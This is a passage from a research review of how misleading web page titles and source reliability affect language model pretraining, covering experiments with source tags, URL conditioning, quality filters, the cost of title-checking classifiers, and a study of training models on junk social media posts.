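Krasheninnikov and colleagues took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Their training data had two kinds of text about the aliases. Definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", linked an alias to a person and began with a tag, a random string that stood for the definition's source. Question-answer pairs, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", gave facts about the person behind the alias. Each definition and each question was a separate example, so the model had to connect them across documents.

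The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

- In the first stage, one tag always introduced correct definitions and another always introduced wrong ones. If the unreliable tag introduced "abc Socrates", for example, the answers about abc did not fit Socrates. Each tag covered about 1,000 people.
- In the second stage, the model saw about 320 new definitions with each tag, for new people and aliases. There were no questions this time, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was correct.

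They then asked questions about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every new definition were correct. A lower score for a tag meant the model had learned less from the definitions with that tag.

The model did better on aliases with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant", and they averaged their results over 20 repetitions with new tags, aliases and groups of people. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. It also learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

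The model only partly discounted definitions marked with the unreliable tag. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with wrong definitions than on aliases with no definition. It had evidently absorbed some of the false definitions, although doing so probably made the training questions harder to predict. By analogy, a site with a long record of false titles would still mislead a model a little.

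In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for a name ("What is the name of xyz?"), the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. This result has no explanation yet. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to distrust the unreliable tag, but that would not explain the difference, because the model should then have done equally well with the other two. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

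The effect first became noticeable in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be partly because small models don't know facts the task requires, such as that Socrates never lived in the UK. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 and, more weakly, in a tiny model they trained from scratch on a number puzzle. All of these datasets were artificial, and nobody has shown the effect with ordinary web text.

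### How the tags might work

Each training example pushes a model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient from a definition with the gradients from questions about the same alias. After the first stage, these were more alike when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one, so learning a definition with the reliable tag moved the model further towards the right answers. This fits the results, but the researchers don't know why the gradients align.

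They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations which tag had introduced an alias. The classifier failed, so the model probably wasn't looking up the source when it answered. A model might likewise learn less from Daily Health without being able to identify later which of its beliefs came from there.

When the tag came after the person's name, the effect disappeared from the tests that required a name and was weaker in the others. This is probably because a model predicts text from left to right, so a tag can't influence its predictions of the words before it. Page titles also usually put the source after the claim, as in "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds | Daily Health".

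### Training with web addresses

Most extractors drop the title tag, and often the site's name with it. Gao and colleagues restored the source by putting each page's web domain above its text, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They did this for the first 90% of pretraining and left the domains out of the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A model that saw domains throughout did much worse when tested without them, averaging 50.3% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

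With the final phase, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so training with the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the method also helped at three other model sizes and on two other datasets.

TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the test closest to false titles. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, so most of this gain could come from more efficient learning in general rather than from distrust of bad sites.

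Users can also include a web address in the prompt. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. This supports the context view, since the model had learned to answer differently depending on the site. The result doesn't show that false claims on 4chan had less influence on the model's answers when no address was given.

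Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, and the model benefited just as much. The addresses evidently help by showing which pages belong together, even when the names have no meaning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise the text better without distinguishing good sources from bad. Only the first kind of learning would lead it to discount a site that exaggerates.

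Other labels can also help if they are detailed enough. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. With full web addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training, and fine-grained quality scores worked equally well. Free-form descriptions of each page's topic and format saved 20 billion tokens. Coarse versions of the same labels, such as a choice of 24 topics and 24 formats, made no noticeable difference. Combining addresses with quality scores sped up early training, but the final model was no better than an ordinary one.

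Fan and colleagues note that the end of a web address often summarizes the page. Many news sites build it from the headline. The coffee page's address might end in "coffee-prevents-migraine-study-finds", which would put the false title back into the training text after an extractor had removed it.

However, both teams excluded the addresses placed above the text from the loss, so a model learns to predict the body from the address but is not trained to produce the address itself. The same method could separate the two terms of the loss on a titled page. Researchers could train one model in the ordinary way and another with the titles visible but excluded from the loss. If only the first model came to treat the false titles as true, the title term would be the cause.

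### When source labels make a model worse

Labels can also make a model worse at working out a source for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Each grammar was defined by five choices between two sets of rules, giving 32 possible grammars. Half of the training strings had a label that revealed some or all of these choices, and the rest had no label.

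After training, the researchers gave each model the start of a string with no label and checked whether it completed the string grammatically. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

| Choices revealed by the labels in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
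| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

With only five symbols to go on, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. With 25, all the models trained with labels did at least slightly better than the one without. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

p(next | prompt) = Σₛ p(next | prompt, s) × p(s | prompt)

Here s is the source, which in this experiment is the grammar. The first factor describes what a given source would write next, and the second describes how likely the prompt is to come from that source. Labels help a model learn the first factor but give it less training on the second.

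Suppose a model is asked "Does coffee prevent migraine?" and assigns "no" a probability of 90% if the text comes from a medical journal and 20% if it comes from a clickbait site. If it gives the journal an 80% probability of being the source, it answers "no" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. If it can't distinguish the two sources and gives each 50%, that probability falls to 55%. The question is short and contains few clues to its source, so a model trained with labels could do badly on it.

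Artificial grammars are very different from web pages, and Gao and colleagues found improvements on real tests. But they usually put five worked examples before each question, which may have given their models enough context to avoid the problem.

### Whether finished models act on what they know about sources

A chatbot that searches the web has the source in its context, so it doesn't need to remember where a claim came from. But it can still misjudge how reliable the source is, or fail to use a correct judgment. For example, it might treat Daily Health as usually right, or correctly rate the site as often wrong but repeat its title anyway. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, describes a benchmark called Learn2Discern, whose creators distinguish between these two mistakes. The benchmark pairs altered answers with real news outlets whose reliability outside raters have scored.

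In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found that models often failed to use their correct judgments about sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction, and gave each document a matching web address. They mixed these documents with irrelevant web pages and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the error rates of three models on the documents written as fan fiction.

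| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Answer from Britannica when fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Summarize both without using the fan fiction's claims | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

When asked, all the models could identify the better sources. They used this ability fairly well when two sources conflicted, but when only one source was relevant, they usually copied it. An obscure health claim is more like the single-source case, since a misleading title may be the only thing on the web that answers the question.

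Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the color of somebody's shirt, into each pair. Gemini failed to give the Reuters version 24% of the time. Most of these failures were "I don't know" answers, which made up about 22% of cases and which the researchers counted as errors. When asked to explain, Gemini usually replied that Reuters was more trustworthy, although it had not used that judgment in its answer.

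These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, but some small models from 2026 still make the same kind of mistake. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave such models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor, a friend or a dog thinks the answer is C. In one experiment, they also told the models how often the source was right.

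It is possible to calculate how much such a hint should count. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

3r / (1 − r)

On a four-option question, a hint from a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 7, which raises its probability from 25% to 70%. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its hint should change nothing, and a hint from a source that is never right should rule out the suggested answer. Yet both models that Guo and colleagues tested in this way became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the source's declared accuracy was zero. The models could follow an explicit negative hint, since they became less likely to choose C when a hint stated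 that the answer was *not* C.

Larger models seem to do better when they can see a source's record. In Guan's third study, two invented villagers forecast a river's level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. At face value, those records justify trusting a new forecast from the better villager 40 percentage points more. The six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, trusted the better villager's forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more.

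Five of the six also gave more credence to the better forecaster's explanations of other natural events, such as a fever that he blamed on goat pens, but almost no extra credence to his explanations involving spirits. A model can therefore limit its trust in a source to certain kinds of claim. That would be useful with a newspaper that is reliable about politics but careless about health, since a single rating per outlet can't capture that difference.

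### Preferences for particular news outlets

Trained models favor some real outlets over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different source labels. The larger models' preferences were strong, and they ranked the outlets similarly.

In a more realistic test, the models chose among three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the source labels noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling them not to favor any source barely helped, and sometimes made the bias stronger.

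The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. Later training also seems to matter, because two models built on the same pretrained version of Llama had markedly different preferences. These results therefore don't show that pretraining taught the models which outlets had been accurate.

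Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured how much models rely on an outlet's name relative to the evidence in an article. They showed models screenshots of news articles and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the name at the top raised the probability of a "yes" from about 1% for the National Enquirer to 99.8% for The New York Times. The model ranked eight outlets much as the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check does, although it overrated the Daily Mail.

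They then wrote a well-sourced and a badly sourced version of each article. A badly sourced article under a respected name still had about an 83% chance of a "yes", while a well-sourced article under a tabloid's name had about 27%. Overall, the outlet mattered 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. It mattered more than the sourcing in five of the seven models they tested and less in the other two.

The question may explain part of this, because it asks about the source, which makes it reasonable to give the source a lot of weight. The model could also recognise good sourcing when asked whether the article cited specific people or records. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's influence by 89%, far more than Khan and colleagues achieved, possibly because it gave the model something else to judge by. The articles in the other experiment may not have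 differed much in quality, which would have left the model with little besides the source to judge by.

### Confidence by source

A model that had learned to discount unreliable sources would be less confident about claims from them. Researchers could test this by grouping the model's claims by the source it learned them from and checking calibration within each group. None of these studies does this for claims learned in training.

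Checking calibration over all claims together can hide a model's failure to discount unreliable sources. Suppose a model learns 100 claims from medical journals, of which 95 are true, and 100 from clickbait sites, of which 55 are true. If it is 75% confident in every claim, it is perfectly calibrated overall, since 150 of the 200 are true. But it is far too confident about the clickbait claims and not confident enough about the journal claims.

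Higuchi and colleagues found that source labels made no significant difference to calibration. However, they pooled the predictions from all their grammars and measured confidence in the next symbol of a string, which contains no true or false claims. Guo and colleagues came closer by comparing a model's response with a source's stated accuracy, but their sources were in the prompt rather than in the training data. The experiment with random tags could be adapted for this purpose, because the researchers know which tag introduced each alias. They would need to record the model's confidence in each answer as well as whether the answer was right.

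### One misleading title on a reliable site

Even a model with perfectly calibrated trust in every site would be misled by some titles. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 titles and 950 of them are accurate. A model with only the newspaper's record to go on should assign each title a 95% probability of being accurate, including the 50 that are wrong. To pick out those 50, it needs information that differs from page to page, such as the wording of the title or the evidence below it. Even Reuters, the trustworthy source in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, misleadingly wrote that Volvo would "go all electric".

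A good reputation can make a false title more harmful. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with one tag whose definitions were correct 95% of the time and another whose definitions were wrong 95% of the time. In the first stage, the model absorbed the rare wrong definitions from the mostly reliable source more than the rare correct ones from the mostly unreliable source. This happened even though the training data included questions and answers that showed which definitions were wrong. A misleading title in a respected newspaper may likewise influence a model more than an accurate one on a poor site.

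A model that discounts a whole site, such as Daily Health, because of its misleading titles will also learn less from the site's accurate articles.

A page's title and body share the same web address, so adding addresses to the training text doesn't help a model discount only the title. A variant of the random-tag experiment could test whether a model can learn to do this. A single source would supply short, headline-style statements that are usually wrong and longer statements that are usually right. If the model later absorbed less from new headlines but as much as before from the longer statements, it would have learned the distinction needed for the coffee page.

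## Whether quality filters remove pages with misleading titles

Developers could try to remove pages with misleading titles before pretraining. Most already score web pages for quality, then drop the low scorers or use them less. However, none of the main filters has agreement between title and body among its listed criteria, so a well-written article with a false title will probably pass. The filters do remove a lot of crude and thin text, some of which must have misleading titles, but the teams that built them did not count such titles before and after filtering.

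### How the main filters score a page

The oldest filters are fixed rules, such as a minimum length, a limit on repeated text and a list of banned words. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *PROPELLA-1*, cite tests in which many common rules barely improved the trained model or made it worse, and a finding that standard rules remove 18% of high-quality tokens. These rules don't check what a title claims. C4's punctuation rule deletes many titles, but only because they lack end punctuation.

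Another method, which the CCNet pipeline introduced, measures how closely a page's wording resembles Wikipedia. A small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts each word from the few words before it, and the page's score is its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per word)

Low perplexity means the text is easy to predict. Suppose a 500-word article averages 8 bits per word, which gives a perplexity of 256. Adding a misleading ten-word title that averages 12 bits per word raises the perplexity to about 270, and a true title with equally unusual wording would raise it by the same amount. Idahl and colleagues note that fluent nonsense scores well on perplexity, while code and other useful but unusual text scores badly.

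The DCLM classifier learns from examples of good text. As Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) explain in *GAPERON*, its builders trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of text they wanted more of: machine-written instruction data, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It uses a program called fastText, which in effect gives each word or short phrase a learned weight and averages the weights over the page. If T is the total weight of the title, B is the total weight of the body, and N is the number of words and phrases, then

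score = (T + B) / N

Nothing in this formula depends on how the title and body relate. If two pages of the same length swapped titles of the same length, one score might rise, but the other would fall by the same amount. More training data would not enable such a classifier to detect a mismatch.

Godey and colleagues suggest that the DCLM classifier may favour a short question followed by a direct answer. If so, the coffee article might score slightly higher under the clickbait title "Could your morning coffee be the reason you no longer get migraines?"

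FineWeb-Edu is an educational subset of FineWeb. Its builders had a large language model rate a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those ratings on the rest. The large model might detect that a title overstates its article and still rate the page highly, because it is rating usefulness for teaching, and a teacher could well use the coffee article as an example of a weak study. If the large model rarely lowered a rating because of a false title, the small classifier would have little chance to learn to do so.

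Idahl and colleagues report that selecting educational pages also favours education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. That probably removes a good deal of celebrity clickbait, but it may remove less of the misleadingly titled health content, which often looks educational. In Zhou and Zhang's survey of Chinese news, health had the largest share of heavily slanted headlines.

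### Keeping the highest of several scores

Because classifiers differ in which pages they score highly, some teams combine several. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes one such system. Following NVIDIA's method for Nemotron-CC, the team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three classifiers: a fastText classifier named after the same Reddit forum, another called PreSelect, and FineWeb-Edu's. The team used fixed thresholds to convert each score to a bucket from 0 to 19, then assigned each document to a quality tier based on the highest of its three buckets. The top tier contains 947 million documents, about 12% of the total.

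Suppose the three classifiers put the coffee article in buckets 19, 12 and 6. Its final bucket is the highest of these, 19, the same as if all three had agreed. This rule keeps a useful page that only one classifier rates highly, but it also lets through a bad page that only one classifier overrates. If each classifier wrongly gave 5% of bad pages a top score, and their mistakes were independent, about 14% of bad pages would reach the top tier. Real classifiers probably share some mistakes, which would bring the figure closer to 5%.

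This method also makes a mismatch detector useless as a fourth classifier. Even if the detector put the coffee article in bucket 0, the highest score would still be 19. The detector would have to act as a veto instead.

Before this scoring, the K2 Team applied the rules it had used for an earlier model. *K2-V2* (2025), its report on that model, lists checks on web addresses, line-by-line cleaning, document-level filters and duplicate removal. The report also recommends repeating better documents more often in training, and calls the number of years a document persists a simple but effective sign of quality. But persistence is a poor guide to whether a title is right, as the university page with the outdated admissions title shows.

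### Two pages and their likely scores

These filters might misjudge two hypothetical pages about the headache-diary study. The first is a clear, well-edited version of the Daily Health article. It explains how the diaries worked and why the result may be due to chance, but its title is still "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds". The second is a patient's blog post called "Coffee drinkers at my clinic had slightly fewer migraines". It is short, has spelling mistakes and few full stops, and is surrounded by adverts, but it reports the figures correctly.

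The scores below are predictions based on how the filters work. They assume that the text extractor kept both titles.

| Filter | Good article, false title | Crude post, accurate title | Could it detect the mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Passes | May fail for length or punctuation | No |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | Scores well | Scores badly | No |
| DCLM classifier | Scores well | Scores badly | No, because it only adds up word weights |
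| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Scores well | Scores badly | Only if the large model often marked such pages down |
| Highest of three scores | Reaches a high tier | Reaches a low tier unless one classifier likes it | No, because any other high score would override the low one |
| Gaperon classifier | Scores well, perhaps with a deduction for accuracy | Scores badly for grammar and depth | Possibly, if the relevant text comes early |

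In this case, filtering would keep the misleading title and remove the accurate one. But many misleading pages have other faults that filters can detect. The yoga page from the first section, whose text only advertises a course, might fail a filter for marketing. So filters may remove many off-topic pages but keep exaggerated titles on respectable articles. Filtering could raise or lower the overall share of mismatched titles, depending on how common each kind is.

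### Filters that ask about accuracy

Godey and colleagues built the Gaperon models, which write French and English, and wanted a filter that did not specifically favour educational text. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality on six criteria, including factual reliability and logical coherence. They trained a small classifier on those labels. A false title could count against a page on either factual reliability or logical coherence.

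The small classifier reads only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words). The lead researcher's warning in the coffee article comes near the end, so the classifier might never reach it. The classifier also gave the same label as Llama for only 81% of 10,000 pages, and most of its errors were between neighbouring grades. If a false title lowered a page by only one grade, the classifier could easily miss the difference.

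Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, came closer to comparing titles with page text. They built a Chinese training set and had three large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, score a sample of pages. The models received both the title and the body, and the scoring criteria included the accuracy of the information, so the models could mark a page down if its title went beyond its text.

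But the small model that scored the whole crawl received only the publication date and the body, so it could not learn to deduct points based on the title. Adding the title to its input would help only partly. The model splits a long page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each window separately and averages only the highest scores, so it would still not compare a title with a caveat in a later window.

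Gan and colleagues also deleted low-scoring sentences from the pages they kept, which removed about 11% of the remaining tokens. Their instructions favour informative sentences and valid reasoning that uses words such as "because" and "therefore". A caveat like "The difference may be due to chance" contains no such word. If the filter deleted it, the coffee article would become more misleading, since its text would no longer qualify the claim in its title. The filter might keep the caveat, though, because the instructions also reward accuracy and sentences that connect a passage to its context.

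### Eighteen labels instead of one score

Idahl and colleagues argue that a single score gives too little information about a document. Their propella-1 models, which have up to 4 billion parameters, label each document on 18 properties, including writing quality, reasoning, commercial bias and how quickly the content goes out of date. The researchers have released labels for just over 3 billion documents from FineWeb-2, Nemotron-CC and other collections.

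The researchers tested the propella-1 models on 3,000 documents by comparing their labels with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The largest model's agreement score was 0.779, and the smallest model's was 0.729. These scores are averages over 17 properties and exclude the written summary of each document. Eleven of the 17 properties use a form of kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so a score of 0.779 does not mean that 77.9% of the labels were right. People did not check the labels, and the researchers warn that propella-1 and Gemini could share the same errors because propella-1 learned from the labels of other large models.

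The rubric, which runs to about 8,000 words, contains no test of title against body. It mentions headings only to say that substantive ones count towards a document's length. A few of the properties would still catch some mismatched pages:

- Content integrity measures whether a document is complete. It should flag "Why the bridge fell" if the text stops after two paragraphs.
- Commercial bias covers marketing presented as information, so it should flag the yoga page.
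- Content quality allows a poor rating for "questionable information". The coffee article would probably still do well, because its text is careful.

The property left out of the test, a neutral one-sentence description of the document, could be more useful for finding titles that name the wrong topic, though it would miss most exaggerations. A developer could compare each description, usually under 100 characters long, with the page's title without processing the whole page again. But the descriptions in the rubric mostly name a topic and leave out the finding, as in "News report on European Central Bank interest rate decisions." For the coffee page, a description such as "News report on a study of coffee and migraine" would fit a false title as well as a true one.

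Idahl and colleagues also labelled 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers. Higher tiers were better on average, but the top one still contained incomplete documents, thin content and pure marketing. A document can evidently get a high combined score despite a specific fault. That could also be true of documents with false titles, though the researchers did not look for them.

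### Recovering useful pages from lower tiers

Idahl and colleagues had not yet trained models on data selected with their labels, but Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) did so with a similar set in *Unlocking Latent Value*. They started from the twelve labels of the Essential-Web scheme, which include reasoning depth, educational level and technical correctness. They then added two more, one for how long a page's information stays valid and one for how closely it is tied to a particular culture.

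The researchers' web pages were already sorted into 200 quality buckets, based on three classifiers as in Nemotron-CC. The researchers took pages from buckets 191 to 199, just below the top bucket, and looked for labels that would pick out the most useful pages. For each label value, they trained a model on the pages with that value, then they tested 12 combinations of the best labels. The best overall combination kept the 10.3% of the data that was above a general-audience level, required substantial reasoning and would not go out of date.

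The researchers measured "answer loss", for which lower is better. In their largest runs, which used 56.6 billion training tokens, training on the selected pages gave a loss on a set of maths problems that was 18.0% lower than training on unselected pages from the same buckets, and 10.9% lower than training on the top bucket. On two coding tests, the loss was 13.7% lower than for the top bucket. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it was 2.0% lower than for the unselected pages but slightly higher than for the top bucket. Selection also helped with buckets 150 to 190, which many developers would throw away.

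The rule against pages that go out of date would affect titles mainly by removing news, since news and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive text. It would probably remove the Express article on air pollution and the coffee report, along with many accurate news stories. It could keep a permanent advice page titled "How coffee prevents migraine", even if the page's only evidence was the headache-diary study.

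The label for technical correctness, which covers errors of fact and form, seems more relevant to misleading titles. Selecting pages rated highly correct improved results, especially on coding, but the best combination did not include this label. Training on pages marked as truncated snippets made the models worse, which supports removing pages whose text cuts off before reaching the content described in the title.

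### What the gains measure

The case for filtering is strong if the aim is a generally capable model. Idahl and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu matched the next-best open dataset on MMLU with about an eighth of the training tokens. Varshney and colleagues show that choosing pages better can still produce large gains after ordinary filtering. These findings also support the data-quality view that the general character of the text matters.

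The tests mostly involve maths, code and multiple-choice questions. None of them measures whether a model exaggerates the results of a weak study. A model that routinely overstated such results, with headlines like "Coffee prevents migraine", could still do very well on all of them. The gains are therefore poor evidence that filtering reduces overclaiming, although it may do so.

Some of the gains may also come from choosing text that resembles the tests. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 test questions, with their answers, into a sample of 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked all the questions from MMLU and from a set of school maths problems in the top 5%. If test questions had leaked onto the web, keeping only that top 5% would make them about 20 times as common in the training data. The Gaperon classifier did not rank the questions especially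 high.

Gaperon's results show that test scores can differ widely from other measures of quality. In trials with small models, the top tenth of pages ranked by Gaperon's classifier worked about as well as FineWeb-Edu. But the finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on English tests, compared with 77.7% for OLMo 2, a similar open model. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their training methods may explain part of the gap. However, Llama 3.3 70B, used to judge how well the models continued existing texts, often rated Gaperon's writing higher.

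That judgment warrants some caution because an earlier Llama model supplied the labels for the filter, and the judge and that earlier model may favor similar text. The judge also rated grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, but not whether claims were supported.

Godey and colleagues then deliberately trained a version of the model on the test questions, and its English average rose to 74.0%. As they increased the share of test questions in this training to 50%, the judge's ratings for coherence, style and originality fell by about half a point out of five. Higher test scores don't guarantee better writing, so they probably don't guarantee more careful claims either.

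### What an entailment check would cost

A developer could test directly whether titles match their pages by running an entailment classifier over a whole crawl, as Matsumaru and colleagues did for headline-writing data. The text extractor would have to keep each title, or the developer would have to recover it from the original HTML.

Propella-1's speed gives a rough idea of the cost. On an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, the 4-billion-parameter model needs 10.3 GPU-hours for a million documents. For the K2 Team's collection,

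7,751 million documents × 10.3 GPU-hours per million ≈ 80,000 GPU-hours

With 1,000 chips, this would take a little over three days. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, it would cost about $240,000. For comparison, training the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model took 164,000 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip. Checking only the K2 Team's top tier would take about 9,800 GPU-hours and cost about $29,000.

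The estimate should be about right for documents of this length. The K2 Team's documents average 871 tokens, and Propella-1's published speeds imply an average of about 1,050 tokens per document in its speed test, after subtracting its instructions. A title check would also produce a one-word answer instead of 18 labels, but this would save little because most of the computation goes into processing the document. Idahl and colleagues' speed figures also hold up at scale, since labelling about 500 million documents on older chips took close to the time implied by their small test on those chips.

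Smaller classifiers need much less compute. Godey and colleagues scored 6.5 billion pages in about 2,800 GPU-hours on AMD chips, or 0.43 GPU-hours per million pages. But their classifier is limited to 512 tokens, so it would be unreliable for titles that only a later passage contradicts.

Developing a good classifier may be harder than paying to run it. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks refining their rubric, while training took only a few hours on four chips. A rubric for titles would need rules for the kinds that entailment handles badly, such as questions, jokes and titles that withhold information. People would also need to label examples of each kind of mismatch so the developer could tell whether the classifier had learned to recognise exaggeration or only clickbait style.

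Classifier errors would be a serious problem because most titles are probably fair. In Matsumaru and colleagues' sample of English news, the full article did not support 7.2% of headlines, and their classifier was wrong 8.3% of the time. If both figures applied to a web crawl, and the classifier were equally accurate on fair and unsupported titles, then out of 1,000 pages it would correctly flag 66 of the 72 with unsupported titles, but also 77 of the 928 with fair ones. More than half of the flagged pages would have fair titles.

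Discarding every flagged page would therefore waste a lot of good text. The K2 Team makes a related argument about machine-written maths and code, that a wrong answer adds only a little noise to a document whose other tokens may still be useful for training. This applies less well to titles, because random errors can partly cancel out, while exaggerated titles all err in the same direction. But it is still a reason to delete the title and keep the article, so that a wrongly flagged page would lose only its title.

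On the context view, deleting exaggerated titles would prevent a model from learning that a site exaggerates. A compromise would be to leave flagged titles in place but exclude them from the loss, as Gao and colleagues did with web addresses.

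## Whether attention-seeking text harms a model more broadly

Developers would have a reason to remove clickbait if attention-seeking text damaged models more broadly, even if misleading titles did no harm. Xing and colleagues tested this in their "brain rot" study by training chatbots on posts from X. Short, popular posts did a lot of damage. The evidence that clickbait style harms models is much weaker, and most of it comes from one model.

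### Two definitions of junk

The researchers started with a million public posts and picked out junk in two ways. The first used only length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions (likes, reposts, replies and quotes), while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. A good post could therefore count as junk if it was short and popular.

For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled each post as junk or high quality. Its instructions listed sensational headlines in clickbait language as junk, along with unsupported claims, misinformation, spam, posts that show off a perfect life, and posts too brief to have any substance. The definition therefore covers much more than clickbait, though "the clickbait definition" is a convenient name for it.

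Three researchers labelled a sample of posts by the same criteria, and their labels matched GPT-4o-mini's on 76% of the posts. But two sets of random labels with the same proportions of junk would match on about 53%. Of the 53 posts that GPT-4o-mini labelled junk, the researchers labelled 16 high quality.

The team then continued pretraining four chatbots: Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. They trained each copy of a model for three passes over 1.22 million tokens of posts, varying the share of junk from 0% to 100% across copies. Further training on raw text makes a chatbot worse at following instructions, so the team then instruction-tuned every copy on 5,000 examples. They gave the original models the same tuning for comparison.

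### What happened to the four models

The main reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, has 1,172 school science questions. The table shows how many of them Llama 3 8B answered correctly when told to think step by step. Without training on posts, it scored 77.2%.

| Share of junk in the posts | Junk means popular and short | Junk means clickbait or superficial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
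| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Scores fell as the share of popular, short posts in the training data rose, but clickbait lowered scores only once it had replaced all the good posts. If this pattern held in pretraining, clickbait would hardly affect reasoning, because no ordinary web crawl consists entirely of clickbait.

Clickbait barely changed the other three models' scores. With all junk instead of none, Qwen2.5 7B scored 2.6 points lower, Qwen3 4B 0.7 lower and the smallest model 0.3 lower. Differences of that size could easily be chance on a test with 1,172 questions. Xing and colleagues report a non-trivial average effect on reasoning for both definitions of junk, but on this test Llama accounts for 8.9 of the 12.5 points the four models lost to clickbait. Popular, short posts lowered every model's score by at least 3.9 points. They also seem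 to affect larger models. Llama 3 70B lost 5 points on the same questions when it answered without written reasoning, although that experiment had no control posts.

Results were similar on RULER, a long-context test of whether a model can find and combine information scattered through about 4,000 tokens. Training only on clickbait lowered Llama's score from 93.8 to 86.2, while training on popular, short posts lowered it from 89.7 to 71.0. Clickbait lowered the larger Qwen models' scores by about a point or less.

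The safety results depend on the test. On AdvBench, where GPT-4o rates how dangerous a model's replies to harmful requests are, Llama's risk score was 61.4 before training on posts, 83.8 after training on high-quality posts and 84.4 after training on clickbait. Nearly all of the increase came from training on posts of any kind. The other safety test provides better evidence that clickbait itself is harmful, since risk rose from 61.8 when none of the posts were clickbait to 70.2 when all of them were.

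The researchers also gave the models a multiple-choice personality test. Llama scored 46.1 on psychopathy after clickbait training, compared with 25.8 after training on the high-quality posts, but it also scored as more agreeable and less narcissistic. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.4 on psychopathy after either kind of training. These results show no clear general effect of clickbait.

### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

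Models trained on junk often got questions wrong because they answered without reasoning first. Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify Llama's wrong answers by type of error. Answering without reasoning was the most common error even in the control model, and training on junk made it more common.

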